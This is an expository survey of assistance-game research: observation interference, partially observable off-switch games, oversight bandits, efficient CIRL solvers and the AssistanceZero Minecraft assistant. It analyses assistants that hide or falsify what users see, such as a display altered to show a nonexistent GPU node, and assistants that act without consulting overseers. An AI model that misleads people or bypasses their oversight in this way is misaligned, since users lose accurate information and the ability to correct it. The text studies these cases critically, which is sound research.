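A partially observable assistance game (POAG) is the tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴬ}, T, {Θ, R}, {Ωᴴ, Ωᴬ}, O, P₀, γ⟩. Emmons and colleagues add only the observation sets Ωᴴ and Ωᴬ and the rule O to the 2016 definition. O(oᴴ, oᴬ | s′, aᴴ, aᴬ) is the probability that the human observes oᴴ and the assistant observes oᴬ when their actions lead to state s′. Each player chooses actions using only their own past observations and actions, except that the human also knows θ. Because O depends on both actions, each player can change what the other sees. For example, the assistant could switch on a warning light or fog up the window of the tank.

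The reduction to a small POMDP no longer works in a POAG, because both players can keep receiving private observations and the coordinator's hidden state grows with their histories, as it did for the two rescuers. The assistant's belief about θ is also not enough to plan with. The human doesn't know what the assistant's sensor has picked up, so she can't work out what it believes and needs a belief about its belief.

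The number of possible policies grows very quickly as the game gets longer. Suppose a player chooses between two actions each morning and then gets one of two readings. Over five mornings, the player might have to choose in 31 different situations, so there are 2³¹, or about two billion, possible policies. A sixth morning raises the number to 2⁶³, or about nine quintillion.

No better reduction can fix this in general. Any two-player Dec-POMDP can be written as a POAG in which Θ has only one member, so that the human has no preference to hide. POAGs are therefore as hard to solve as general Dec-POMDPs. If the players could tell each other everything they observe, the problem would turn back into a POMDP, which is probably easier to solve. Emmons and colleagues see this as a reason to let them communicate.

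### Less informative signals

Emmons and colleagues need a way to compare signals so that they can say when an assistant is hiding something. They use an idea from the statistician David Blackwell, who in the 1950s called one signal less informative than another if it is a *garbling* of the other, meaning that someone could produce it by adding random mistakes to the other. Suppose a warning light is right about the milk 90% of the time, and a flatmate who reports its colour gets it wrong one time in eight. The flatmate's report is right 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8, or 80%, of the time. A light that is right 80% of the time is therefore a garbling of the 90% light, but the 90% light is not a garbling of the 80% one.

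Formally, signal P is at least as informative as signal P̂ if some random rule F turns observations from P into observations with the same probabilities as P̂. The same F has to work in every state, because the person applying it doesn't know the state. Many pairs of signals can't be ranked this way, such as a light for sour milk and a light for missing beans, because neither is a garbling of the other.

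An assistant's action is *observation-interfering* if some other action would have the same effect on the world and the payoff but would give the human a more informative signal whatever she does. Requiring the same effect excludes cases where the assistant must choose between informing her and getting something done.

A person deciding alone never does worse in expectation with the more informative signal, because she can always apply F to it and act on the result, which gives her the same expected payoff as the poorer signal. This is the standard result that the value of information is never negative. An assistant that shares her payoff would therefore seem to have no reason to interfere.

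That conclusion is correct if everything the assistant observes is also available to the human. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs software on a remote computer where logging is switched off. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected payoff of −0.5, so she skips it and gets 0. If the assistant switches logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a successful installation, for an expected payoff of 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore switches logging on, even though the log will reveal its failures. Emmons and colleagues prove that whenever the assistant has no private information, some optimal policy pair involves no interfering actions.

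### A list with the wrong versions missing

The first reason for the assistant to interfere arises when it has private information and no other way to pass it on. A user wants to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards, and types a command that lists the available versions. There are ten versions. She sees which are available, and the assistant sees which are compatible with the other software on the machine. Before the list appears, the assistant can remove any versions from it. She then installs one, and the payoff is 1 if it is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

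The assistant has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible actions, and all of them interfere except hiding nothing. If it hides nothing, the human has to guess among the available versions, and she is right about 53% of the time under the probabilities in the paper's formal version of the game. If it hides every incompatible version, any version she picks from the rest will be right. Every optimal policy pair in this game requires interfering actions, even though the human is perfectly rational.

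The filtering works even if she doesn't know about it. Emmons and colleagues say that a human *observes naively* if she acts as she would with an assistant that never interfered. A naive user reads the short list as if nothing had been filtered out, and still gets a working version.

#### One action and a whole policy

This seems to contradict the result that information never hurts, because a user who knows only that some versions are missing has lost information. If she also knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she gains information, since she can infer that everything on the short list is compatible.

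Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition, which compares policies instead of actions. An assistant's policy interferes if, at some step, a different rule would have had the same effects on the world and the payoff but made the human's next observation more informative to someone who knew the rule. The filtering assistant interferes under the first definition but not the second.

The second definition also covers physical actions that send a message. If an assistant knows that a door is locked and visibly tries the handle, the person watching learns that the door is locked. If it doesn't try the handle, it withholds this information from her, which counts as interference at the policy level even though it has done nothing to her senses.

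In every POAG, at least one optimal policy pair avoids interference at the policy level. To prove this, Emmons and colleagues start with any optimal pair in which the assistant interferes and replace the assistant's policy with a more informative one that has the same effects. The human can apply the garbling herself and then act as before, so the payoff doesn't fall. But there are infinitely many policies, so each replacement might have a still more informative one above it. They therefore choose the optimal policy that leaves the least uncertainty (entropy) about the state, because no policy with the same effects can be more informative.

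This extends the value-of-information result from one decision-maker to two who share a payoff. But the proof only shows that an optimal pair does not need such interference, and it depends on the human knowing the assistant's policy and responding to it optimally.

A human who knows the assistant's policy also won't be misled on average. She can treat the assistant as part of her environment and work out the probability of each state from what she has seen. Her beliefs will then be *calibrated*, meaning that things she considers 70% likely are true 70% of the time. Interference can make her less certain without making her probabilities wrong, which is why Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". Few people know their assistant's policy this well, and someone who doesn't could easily form false beliefs.

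#### If the assistant could just say so

The CUDA assistant would not need to hide anything if it could send ten yes-or-no answers about compatibility. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant has a free channel to the human with enough messages to report everything it observes, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never takes an interfering action and the human observes naively. They still expect interference to matter in practice, even for assistants that can write to their users, because reading messages takes time and people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other.

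A filtered list spares the user the extra reading that a compatibility report requires. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future assistants could disclose that they are filtering and let users turn the filter off. For CUDA, a line such as "4 incompatible versions hidden" would be enough.

### Finding out what she prefers

The second reason concerns information that the human has. A user is choosing between two nodes (computers in a cluster) to run a job. Some nodes have graphics processors (GPUs), and others have only ordinary processors (CPUs) made by AMD or Intel. She cares a lot about whether she gets a GPU or a CPU node, and a little about whether a CPU is from AMD or Intel. The assistant knows neither preference. It watches her choose and later has to choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for her. The right choice by the user is worth 1, and the right choice by the assistant is worth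 10.

If both nodes on offer are CPU nodes, her choice shows which brand she likes but not whether she would have preferred a GPU. The assistant can alter the display so that one of them appears to be a GPU node. If all her possible preferences are equally likely, an honest display gives an expected payoff of 1 + 5 = 6, because she gets the brand she likes but the assistant has to guess later whether she prefers a CPU or a GPU. The altered display gives 0.5 + 10 = 10.5, because she gets a random brand but the assistant learns which type she prefers.

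This is interference at both levels, and it is much less benign than the filtered list. The user who installed CUDA would have been right to believe what she saw, but this user picks a GPU node that doesn't exist. If the four possible pairs of nodes are equally likely and she knows what the assistant does, she will realise that only half the GPU nodes she sees are real. The game's payoff does not include what she might think of an assistant that does this.

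An honest assistant could also get 10.5. When both nodes are CPU nodes, the user could ignore the brands and pick the first to mean "I prefer GPUs" or the second to mean "I prefer CPUs". This pair of policies is also optimal, but it needs a prior agreement that overrides her immediate preference, and Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible. In their terms, a human *acts naively* if she picks the best immediate payoff whenever her choice doesn't affect what happens next in the world. In this game, no optimal pair combines a human who acts naively with an assistant that doesn't interfere.

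Letting the assistant talk to the human doesn't help, because she has the information the assistant lacks and needs a way to send it. If both can report everything to each other, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which she is naive and the assistant never interferes at either level. In the cluster example, the assistant would need to ask only one question. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking is reasonable for one decision but becomes a burden when an assistant makes many.

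### Withholding details from a noisy human

The third reason does not require either side to have private information. A user has to run a command with one of two options, called flags. The wrong flag is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her either the full manual page, which gives the right flag and its value, or a short summary, which gives only the right flag. The summary is a garbling of the manual page.

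A perfectly rational user picks the right flag with either page, for an expected payoff of 4. A Boltzmann-rational user makes more mistakes when less is at stake. These are the results for β = 1.

| What she reads | Value of the right flag, as she sees it | Chance of picking it | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual page | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual page | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Summary | 4 on average | 98.2% | 3.93 |

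The two manual cases average 3.86, less than the 3.93 from the summary. She gets the choice wrong 27% of the time when she learns that it hardly matters, but she is careful every time when she doesn't know how much it matters.

Whether the summary is better than the manual page depends on β. At β = 0.3, the manual page is better, by 3.41 to 3.07, because a very unreliable user needs to know when to concentrate. The summary is better once β is above about 0.77. Emmons and colleagues prove that more information never hurts when β is close enough to 0. But only the product of β and the payoffs affects the user's choices, so for any β they can rescale the payoffs to make a game where the best assistant interferes.

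Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that a long manual page is easier to misread, but their model doesn't include length or reading difficulty. The effect comes entirely from the Boltzmann formula. A different model of human error might reverse the result, and Emmons and colleagues themselves call for work with other models and with human subjects.

### Choosing among five products

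Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which hiding something both conveys and destroys information. A shopper chooses one of five products. Each product has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The shopper sees the first attribute of every product. The assistant sees the second attribute of some of them and may hide products from her. She then chooses among the remaining products by the Boltzmann formula, based only on the first attribute.

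Emmons and colleagues simulated assistants that always hide the same number of products, from none to four, and ran 30,000 trials for each setting. The best such assistant hides the products whose second attribute is lowest, and treats an attribute it can't see as 0.5.

The first set of simulations gave the assistant two private observations and varied the shopper's reliability from β = 0.01 to β = 100. When her choices were almost random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for her, even though it knew less about the products than she did. As she became more reliable, hiding too many products wasted what she knew. A second set varied the number of second attributes the assistant could see. When it saw none, every additional hidden product lowered the payoff. The more it saw, the more hiding products raised the payoff, up to a point.

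Simple averages give the exact payoffs at the extremes, where she either always picks the best product she can see or picks at random.

| Products hidden | Reliable shopper, assistant sees no attributes | Reliable shopper, assistant sees all five | Random shopper, assistant sees all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
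| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

With a reliable shopper, an assistant that sees everything should hide two or three products. If it hides four, the pair does no better than if it had hidden none. A shopper who saw both attributes would get a payoff of about 1.48, so hiding two or three products recovers a little over half of what the pair loses by not talking.

### When waiting wastes what the assistant knows

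Private information also changes the case for deference. The Berkeley dissertation *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability* treats interference and the off switch as two consequences of hiding part of the world. In the original off-switch game, an assistant never loses by waiting for a rational human, because she knows everything relevant that it knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops that assumption and gives each player a private observation before the assistant chooses.

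In the paper's main example, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to suit only version 1.0 (legacy code) or only version 2.0 (modern code), and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
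|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. A user with version 1.0 expects the average of 3 and −5, or −1, so she blocks the code. A user with version 2.0 expects the average of −1 and 5, or 2, so she lets it run. The expected payoff is half of 2, which is 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits for the user's approval only with modern code. Legacy code is worth 3 or −1, for an average of 1. The user blocks modern code on version 1.0 and approves it on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall expected payoff is 7/4, the highest possible for any pair of policies. An assistant that made every decision alone would get 1/2. If the two could pool what they know, they would run the code only when it matched the system, for an expected payoff of 2.

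Neither player makes the kind of mistake seen in the earlier off-switch examples. The user decides correctly given what she knows. But if she makes every decision, whether the code runs can depend only on the system's version, not on the kind of code. Sharing the decisions lets the pair run the code in a better set of cases. The only remaining error is legacy code on version 2.0, which fails harmlessly and accounts for the missing quarter of a point.

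If the user knows the assistant's policy, she can also infer from being asked that the code is modern. She doesn't need this information in this example, because her answers would be the same even if she never considered why the assistant had asked.

Always waiting is still optimal if the assistant's observation is *redundant*, meaning that it provides no information about the state beyond what the human's own observation provides. The human doesn't have to know the full state or even what the assistant saw. By the same argument, if her observation is redundant, the assistant can decide everything.

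Full communication has similar effects. If the assistant can report everything it sees, it has no private information left, and always waiting is optimal. In the file game, this takes two messages, "legacy" and "modern", and the payoff rises to 2. If the user can report her version number instead, never waiting is optimal, and the payoff is also 2. If both can report, always waiting and never waiting are both optimal, so a designer can let the human keep the final decision without losing any payoff.

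### More knowledge and less deference

An assistant can always defer to a human who knows as much as it does, but giving her more information does not always make it defer more, as a variant of the file game shows. In this variant, her system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 1 | −5 |
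| **Version 1.1** | −2 | 3 |
| **Version 2.0** | 3 | 3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant's best policy is to wait every time. She then blocks the code on both kinds of version 1 and approves it on version 2.0, which gives an expected payoff of 1.

Now suppose she sees the full version number. She can safely approve code on version 1.1, where type B is worth 3, and block it on version 1.0, where type B is worth −5. These decisions are right for type B but wrong for type A, which is worth 1 on version 1.0 and −2 on version 1.1. The assistant therefore consults her less than it did when she knew less, running type A itself and waiting only with type B. The payoff rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it still waited every time.

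Knowing less can also make an assistant ask less often. Suppose an assistant could fix every bug in a program. This is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice programmer, depending on whether there are few, some or many bugs, and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert, who may find new bugs introduced by the repair. All six cases are equally likely, and the programmer knows her own skill. An assistant that can count the bugs should go ahead when there are many and ask when there are few or some. If it can only tell "few" from "more than a few", it should ask only when there are few. If it also asked when there were more, an expert would decline, which would avoid a loss of 1 when there are some bugs but give up a gain of 2 when there are many.

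*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* proves similar results for messages. Giving the assistant one more message can make it wait less often, and so can taking a message away from the human. A limited set of messages may tell the human enough to decide well in some cases but not in others. The pair may then do best if the assistant uses its messages only in the cases where they tell her enough, and acts alone in the rest.

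Better information and more messages never lower the payoff of the optimal pair, however much they change who decides. For information, this follows from a 2010 theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, provided that "less information" means adding noise to each player's observation separately. The players' noise can depend on shared random choices, but only if those choices are unrelated to what the players see. Suppose a human and an assistant each see one of two coins, and an action is worth 2 if the coins differ and −1 if they match. Their best expected payoff is 3/4. If the assistant instead sees nothing and the human sees a light that shows whether the coins differ, their best expected payoff is 1. The light contains less information than the two coins together, but it shows the human whether the action is worth taking.

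The guarantee also fails if the human ignores what she could infer from the assistant's choice to wait. Giving the assistant more information still can't make the pair worse off, but giving the human more information sometimes does. The assistant might then prefer that she know less, as in the examples of interference.

An optimal pair maximizes the shared payoff by definition, so when the assistant in such a pair bypasses the human in these games, it is helping her. The paper still treats this as a concern because a payoff function may not express everything she cares about. The paper also assumes that consulting her does not reduce the payoff and that the game lasts one round.

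### A robot that knows the shelf is broken

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* adds penalties for consultation and repeats the game. A contextual bandit is a decision problem in which each round brings a new situation that doesn't depend on earlier actions. In each round, a fixed program proposes an action. The assistant either plays it or asks the human, who can trust the proposal or oversee it (stop it). Only the human knows her preference θ, and only the assistant knows the observation type ω, which determines the probability of each visible outcome of the proposal.

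Both players receive the same payoff, which is the outcome's value to the human, minus a penalty if the assistant asks and another if the human then oversees. The assistant sees the outcome but not its value to the human. The game is therefore still an assistance game, although the assistant has far fewer actions than usual.

The average value of a proposal combines the two pieces of private information:

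f(θ, ω) = Σ O_ω(o) · R_θ(o)

The sum is over the possible outcomes o. The assistant knows O_ω(o), the probability of each outcome, and the human knows R_θ(o), the value of each outcome.

In the paper's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors detect that a shelf bracket is about to give way, which the operator on the floor can't see. If the shelf is sound, the grasp is worth 430 on average. If the bracket is broken, there is a 70% chance that the stack topples, which is worth −1,000, and a 20% chance that the robot drops the item, which is worth −700, so the average is −840. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, while overseeing doesn't lower it. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the operator minds accidents this much. Otherwise, she is a kind of operator who never loses from the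 grasp.

If the operator treats a question from the robot as routine, she relies on her prior. She then values the grasp at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840, or 49, so she would trust it. The robot can predict this, so it has no reason to ask a question that would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision. It goes ahead, and the stack probably falls.

Now suppose they both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. Its question is then enough to make her stop the grasp. Asking is worthwhile if the chance b that she minds, multiplied by the 840 it would save, exceeds 100, so b has to be above about 12%. At b = 50%, the agreement adds 0.3 × (420 − 100), or 96, to the expected payoff. With a charge for overseeing, the threshold becomes

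b* = (charge for asking) / (harm − charge for overseeing)

The operator's prior q about the hazard doesn't appear in this formula, because the question replaces it. If she doesn't treat the question as evidence, asking also requires q to be above a second threshold:

q* = (benefit if safe + charge for overseeing) / (benefit if safe + harm)

This is about 34% in the warehouse, just above her 30%. The two rules leave a region of avoidable harm between them, where b is above b* but q is at most q*. In that region, the robot knows about the danger and stopping would help, but nobody stops it. The gap comes entirely from how she interprets the question. A robot that asked about every grasp wouldn't close it, because its questions would then give her no information about hazards.

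Over many rounds, an operator who ignores questions can still learn from results. In the warehouse, one hazardous grasp is always enough to make her willing to step in. Even if nothing falls, an uneventful pick followed by instability is twice as likely with a broken bracket as with a sound one, so seeing this raises her belief that the bracket is broken from 30% to 46%. She needs more rounds when the evidence is weaker. If alarms follow 30% of hazardous grasps and 10% of safe ones, and she starts with a 5% belief in a hazard, the paper's bounds imply that she needs between 15 and 22 hazardous grasps on average before she is willing to step in.

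The robot can speed this up by asking, even if she takes its question into account only from the next round. The paper compares a robot that asks in every hazardous round with one that never asks. Asking is better if b is above b*/γ, where γ is the discount factor, because the first question adds to the loss now and its benefit begins a round later. At γ = 0.9, the threshold rises from about 12% to 13%. The paper leaves open how asking compares with letting her learn from accidents. In the warehouse, the first grasp goes ahead either way and she learns enough from it alone, so an early question only adds 100 to the loss. With the weaker alarms, an early question could spare her more than a dozen hazardous grasps.

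## Computing an assistant's policy and testing it with people

The file and warehouse games are small enough to solve by hand, but an assistant that works beside someone for an hour needs an algorithm. When both players see the whole world, the coordinator's POMDP has few hidden states. It is still hard to solve because at every step the coordinator must choose among |Aᴴ|^|Θ| rules for the human, each of which gives an action for every θ. Suppose a person and an assistant are cooking, and each can add bread, meat or tomatoes or do nothing. With ten possible recipes, there are 4¹⁰ rules, more than a million, and the coordinator can pair each one with any of the assistant's four actions.

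### Letting the human's knowledge do the work

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents an exact method that doesn't search through the rules. It relies on the human knowing θ. Given the assistant's future responses, she can work out her own best action, so the algorithm can compute it for her.

The method modifies the Bellman update, the standard step for computing a decision's value from the values of what can follow it. A *plan* for the assistant consists of an action now and a further plan for each action the human might take.

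1. Start at the last step, where a plan is a single action, and record what each plan is worth for every state and every θ.
2. Move back one step and build longer plans. Each has a first action aᴬ and a recorded plan v(aᴴ) to follow each human action aᴴ.
3. For each plan, state and θ, compute what every human action would be worth and keep the highest value.
4. Discard any plan that is not the best under some belief, then repeat from step 2 until the first step of the game.
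5. Choose the plan with the highest average value under the prior.

If the payoff can depend on both actions, the value in step 3 is

α(s, θ) = max over aᴴ of [ R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ) · α′(s′, θ) ]

where α′ is the recorded value of the follow-up plan v(aᴴ), and the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

Suppose the coffee machine from the first section will serve only two cups. One plan is to make milky coffee today, then espresso tomorrow if the owner presses the button and milky coffee if she doesn't.

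| She likes | Value if she presses | Value if she stays seated | Recorded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espresso | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Milky coffee | 9 | 19 | 19 |

Averaged under the prior, the first plan is worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 19, or 15.7. This is more than always making milky coffee, which is worth 13.3, or treating a press as a request for milk, which is worth 15.3. The coordinator would have tried four rules for each plan, whereas the update makes one comparison for each taste. With four human actions and ten recipes, the update computes 40 values for each plan instead of trying about a million rules.

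Malik and colleagues prove that the modified update still finds an optimal policy and cuts the time and memory for each step by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|. They timed both versions on a cooking game with two ingredients.

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

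With a third ingredient, the standard update had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

The number of plans still grows very quickly with the length of the game. If the assistant and the human each have four actions, the assistant has 4 plans for one step, 1,024 for two and more than 4 trillion for three. Step 4 removes many of them, but solving long games exactly remains infeasible. Malik and colleagues therefore also built the update into approximate solvers, which examine only a sample of beliefs or possible futures. One of the cooking games they solved this way had about 10¹⁰ states.

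The update also doesn't require the human to be perfectly rational. Instead of the highest value, step 3 can use an average of the values of her actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. This works for any human model in which her choice probabilities depend only on those values, including the Boltzmann formula.

In the solutions, the simulated human teaches the assistant what she wants, though nobody programmed her to. In one game, a sandwich needs one meat and two bread, while soup needs one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. In the optimal pair of policies, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but adding bread wouldn't show the assistant which dish she wants, since both dishes need it. The optimal pair always made the right dish. When the human cooked as if she were alone, and the assistant expected this,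 the pair failed up to half the time.

In a pilot study, 12 people cooked on a screen with both kinds of assistant. The one that expected teaching did better overall, but not significantly (p = 0.08), and it had a clear advantage only with five recipes. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. The researchers had told participants which assistant was a "student" and which was only an "observer", and ten participants had technical backgrounds, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary users would teach without being asked.

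### Building a house without seeing the blueprint

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues gave up exact solutions to handle much larger games. In *AssistanceZero*, a person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about placing and breaking blocks. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. The preference parameter θ is the finished house. The person sees it as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant can't see it. A correct block adds 1 to the shared payoff and an incorrect one subtracts 1. Each player has more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are unavailable at any moment.

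The roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses have a lot in common, so an assistant can help dig a foundation with little information about the house. It needs much more information before it adds decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose a human model and then looked for the assistant's best response to it, which is the simpler of the two reductions to a POMDP. They began with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely after they have led to higher payoffs. An imitation-based human model completed 70.8% of the house on average when working alone. A PPO assistant contributed nothing. The shared payoff also depends on what the human does, so it is a noisy guide to whether the assistant's blocks helped. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to stop placing blocks.

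Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and adding a further training signal for correct ones, raised its contribution to 7.2% of the house. But Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the first change abandons the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant then gains by stopping the human from placing blocks it could place itself.

#### Four predictions and a search

The paper's own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires the result and value of each move. In an assistance game, the result depends on the human's next action and the value depends on θ, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both.

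A single network takes the history of the game as input and outputs suggested assistant actions, an estimate of the total remaining payoff, the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house, and a prediction of the human's next action.

The third output makes 10⁴⁰⁰ goals manageable because it consists of about 11,000 probabilities, ten for each of 1,100 cells, instead of one for every house. The payoff counts blocks separately, so these probabilities are enough to compute an expected payoff, even though they can't express a belief such as "all brick or all wood". If a cell has an 80% chance of being stone in the finished house and a 20% chance of being empty, placing stone there has an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the chances were 40% stone and 60% empty, the expected payoff would be −0.2, and the assistant would do better to leave the cell alone.

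To choose a move, the assistant simulates possible futures from the current position. At each simulated step it takes the action with the highest score:

Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

Here h is the history so far, Q(h, a) is the average result of action a in earlier simulations, and π(a | h) is the probability the network gives that action. N(h, a) counts how often the search has tried the action, N(h) is the total for all actions, and c sets how much to explore. The second term favours actions that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. The algorithm then draws a human action from the network's prediction, computes the next position, and averages the payoff over the predicted goals. When it reaches a position for the first time, it uses the network's estimate of the remaining payoff and updates the averages along the path.

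The algorithm ran 100 simulations per move in training. Afterwards it adjusted the network to suggest the actions the search had favoured and to predict the payoffs, houses and human actions more accurately.

With the same human model as before, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house. The pair completed 79.8%, up from 70.8%, and the human needed 158 block actions instead of 200. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the gain over PPO didn't come from extra computation during play. Removing the network's memory reduced the assistant's contribution to about zero, because it could no longer accumulate evidence about the house.

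#### Which human to train with

An assistant is only useful if its human model resembles real people. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight human models with these recordings. In half of the sessions, an experienced player acted as the assistant. Two of the models learned to build as well as possible, and three imitated the recorded actions. The other three used piKL, a method that starts from an imitation model and searches for better actions that stay close to what that model would do.

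The table shows one model of each main type. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's actions, so lower is better.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | Share of house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for payoff with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Trained for payoff with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The payoff-trained models build far better than people do and predict people's actions badly. The imitator predicts single actions best but builds too slowly, probably because small errors accumulate and lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover. The piKL model predicts almost as well and builds at nearly human speed. When each assistant worked with every human model, the assistants trained with piKL models did best overall and those trained with the payoff-trained models did worst.

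#### Imitation and human feedback

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared their assistant with two built the way companies build language models. For the first, they generated 10,000 sessions with an imitation model, removed the blueprints, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. This assistant resembles a coding tool that completes a programmer's line when it can predict the rest with high confidence. For the second, they used supervised fine-tuning, training the same network further to imitate the experienced player who had served as assistant.

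| Partner for the piKL human | House completed | Human's block actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Next-action prediction | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero had one advantage in this comparison: it could practise in simulation for as long as the researchers liked, with its payoff calculated from the true house. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to imitate, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of settings for it. An assistance game allows practice in simulation only when designers can write down a large collection of realistic goals and score progress towards them.

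Most companies follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this can reward a response for looking helpful, and that judging one response at a time gives a model little reason to ask questions. In an assistance game, the payoff depends on θ and covers the whole interaction. Their experiments support the advantage over imitation, but they didn't test an RLHF assistant, so the advantage over RLHF is still only an argument. In Minecraft, annotators would have had to judge single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, so annotators would often have had to decide whether a step left was more helpful than a step up.

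In a study with human participants, 16 people each built a house five times, once for practice and then in four conditions in varying order. They rated the assistants' helpfulness from 1 to 5. The expert human assistant scored 4.0, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the fine-tuned assistant 1.7. People used significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone (one-sided p < 0.05). Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. If it had built a wall too high and someone broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

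The houses in the study came from the same collection as the training houses. Participants also worked from an exact blueprint, so the study didn't test how well the assistant helps someone who has only a vague idea of what she wants.

### Settling the goal with one block

The piKL builder plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so it has no reason to teach the assistant. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton, assumes a human who does teach, and looks for games in which a single action can be enough to establish what the human wants.

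In one example, a person and an assistant are building one of two four-block shapes and have already put one block on top of another. The wide shape needs two blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places a block, and then the assistant places the last one. Each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1.

Suppose the assistant initially assigns a 20% probability to the wide shape, and she puts her block at the side. If she were building as though alone, she would always do this for the wide shape and half the time for the tall one. With a prior of b for the wide shape, Bayes' rule gives

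b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is only one third when b is 20%, so the assistant puts the last block on top and finishes the tall shape. If she had put her block on top, the assistant would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape, so neither placement gets her the wide one. A higher β doesn't help, because both placements are equally good ways to start the tall shape. Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling. The grass example had the same ceiling, which is why a 50% belief rose only to two in three.

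Their method adds one round of the reasoning that made the button labels more informative. A pedagogic human chooses her block by predicting how a literal assistant, which sometimes picks the worse action, will respond. The final assistant assumes that it is working with her. If the literal assistant follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, she can expect these payoffs:

| She wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
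|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A perfectly rational teacher therefore puts her block at the side only if she wants the wide shape. The final assistant can infer with certainty which shape she wants and finishes it, whatever it believed at the start.

The pedagogic human prefers one placement over the other only because the literal assistant sometimes makes mistakes. If the assistant always took its best action, it would finish the tall shape whichever placement she chose, so both would be equally good for her.

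Lazarski and Fisac call their assistant corrigible because the human can get any of the possible goals whatever the assistant initially believes, as long as it doesn't rule that goal out completely. *One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026), a related Princeton undergraduate thesis, also describes the result as "corrigible by design". Corrigibility in this sense means that the human's actions can redirect the assistant among goals it already considers possible, which is narrower than accepting an off switch.

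The guarantee covers *action-separable* games. In these games, each goal has teaching actions that it shares with no other goal, and teaching does not reduce the payoff below what a fully informed pair would earn. The method checks both conditions in time proportional to |Θ| × |Aᴴ| × |Aᴬ|. If they hold, no pair of policies can do better than the pair it finds, even over the full length of the game. But the game must have at least as many human actions as goals. This rules out the Minecraft game, where goals outnumber human actions by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

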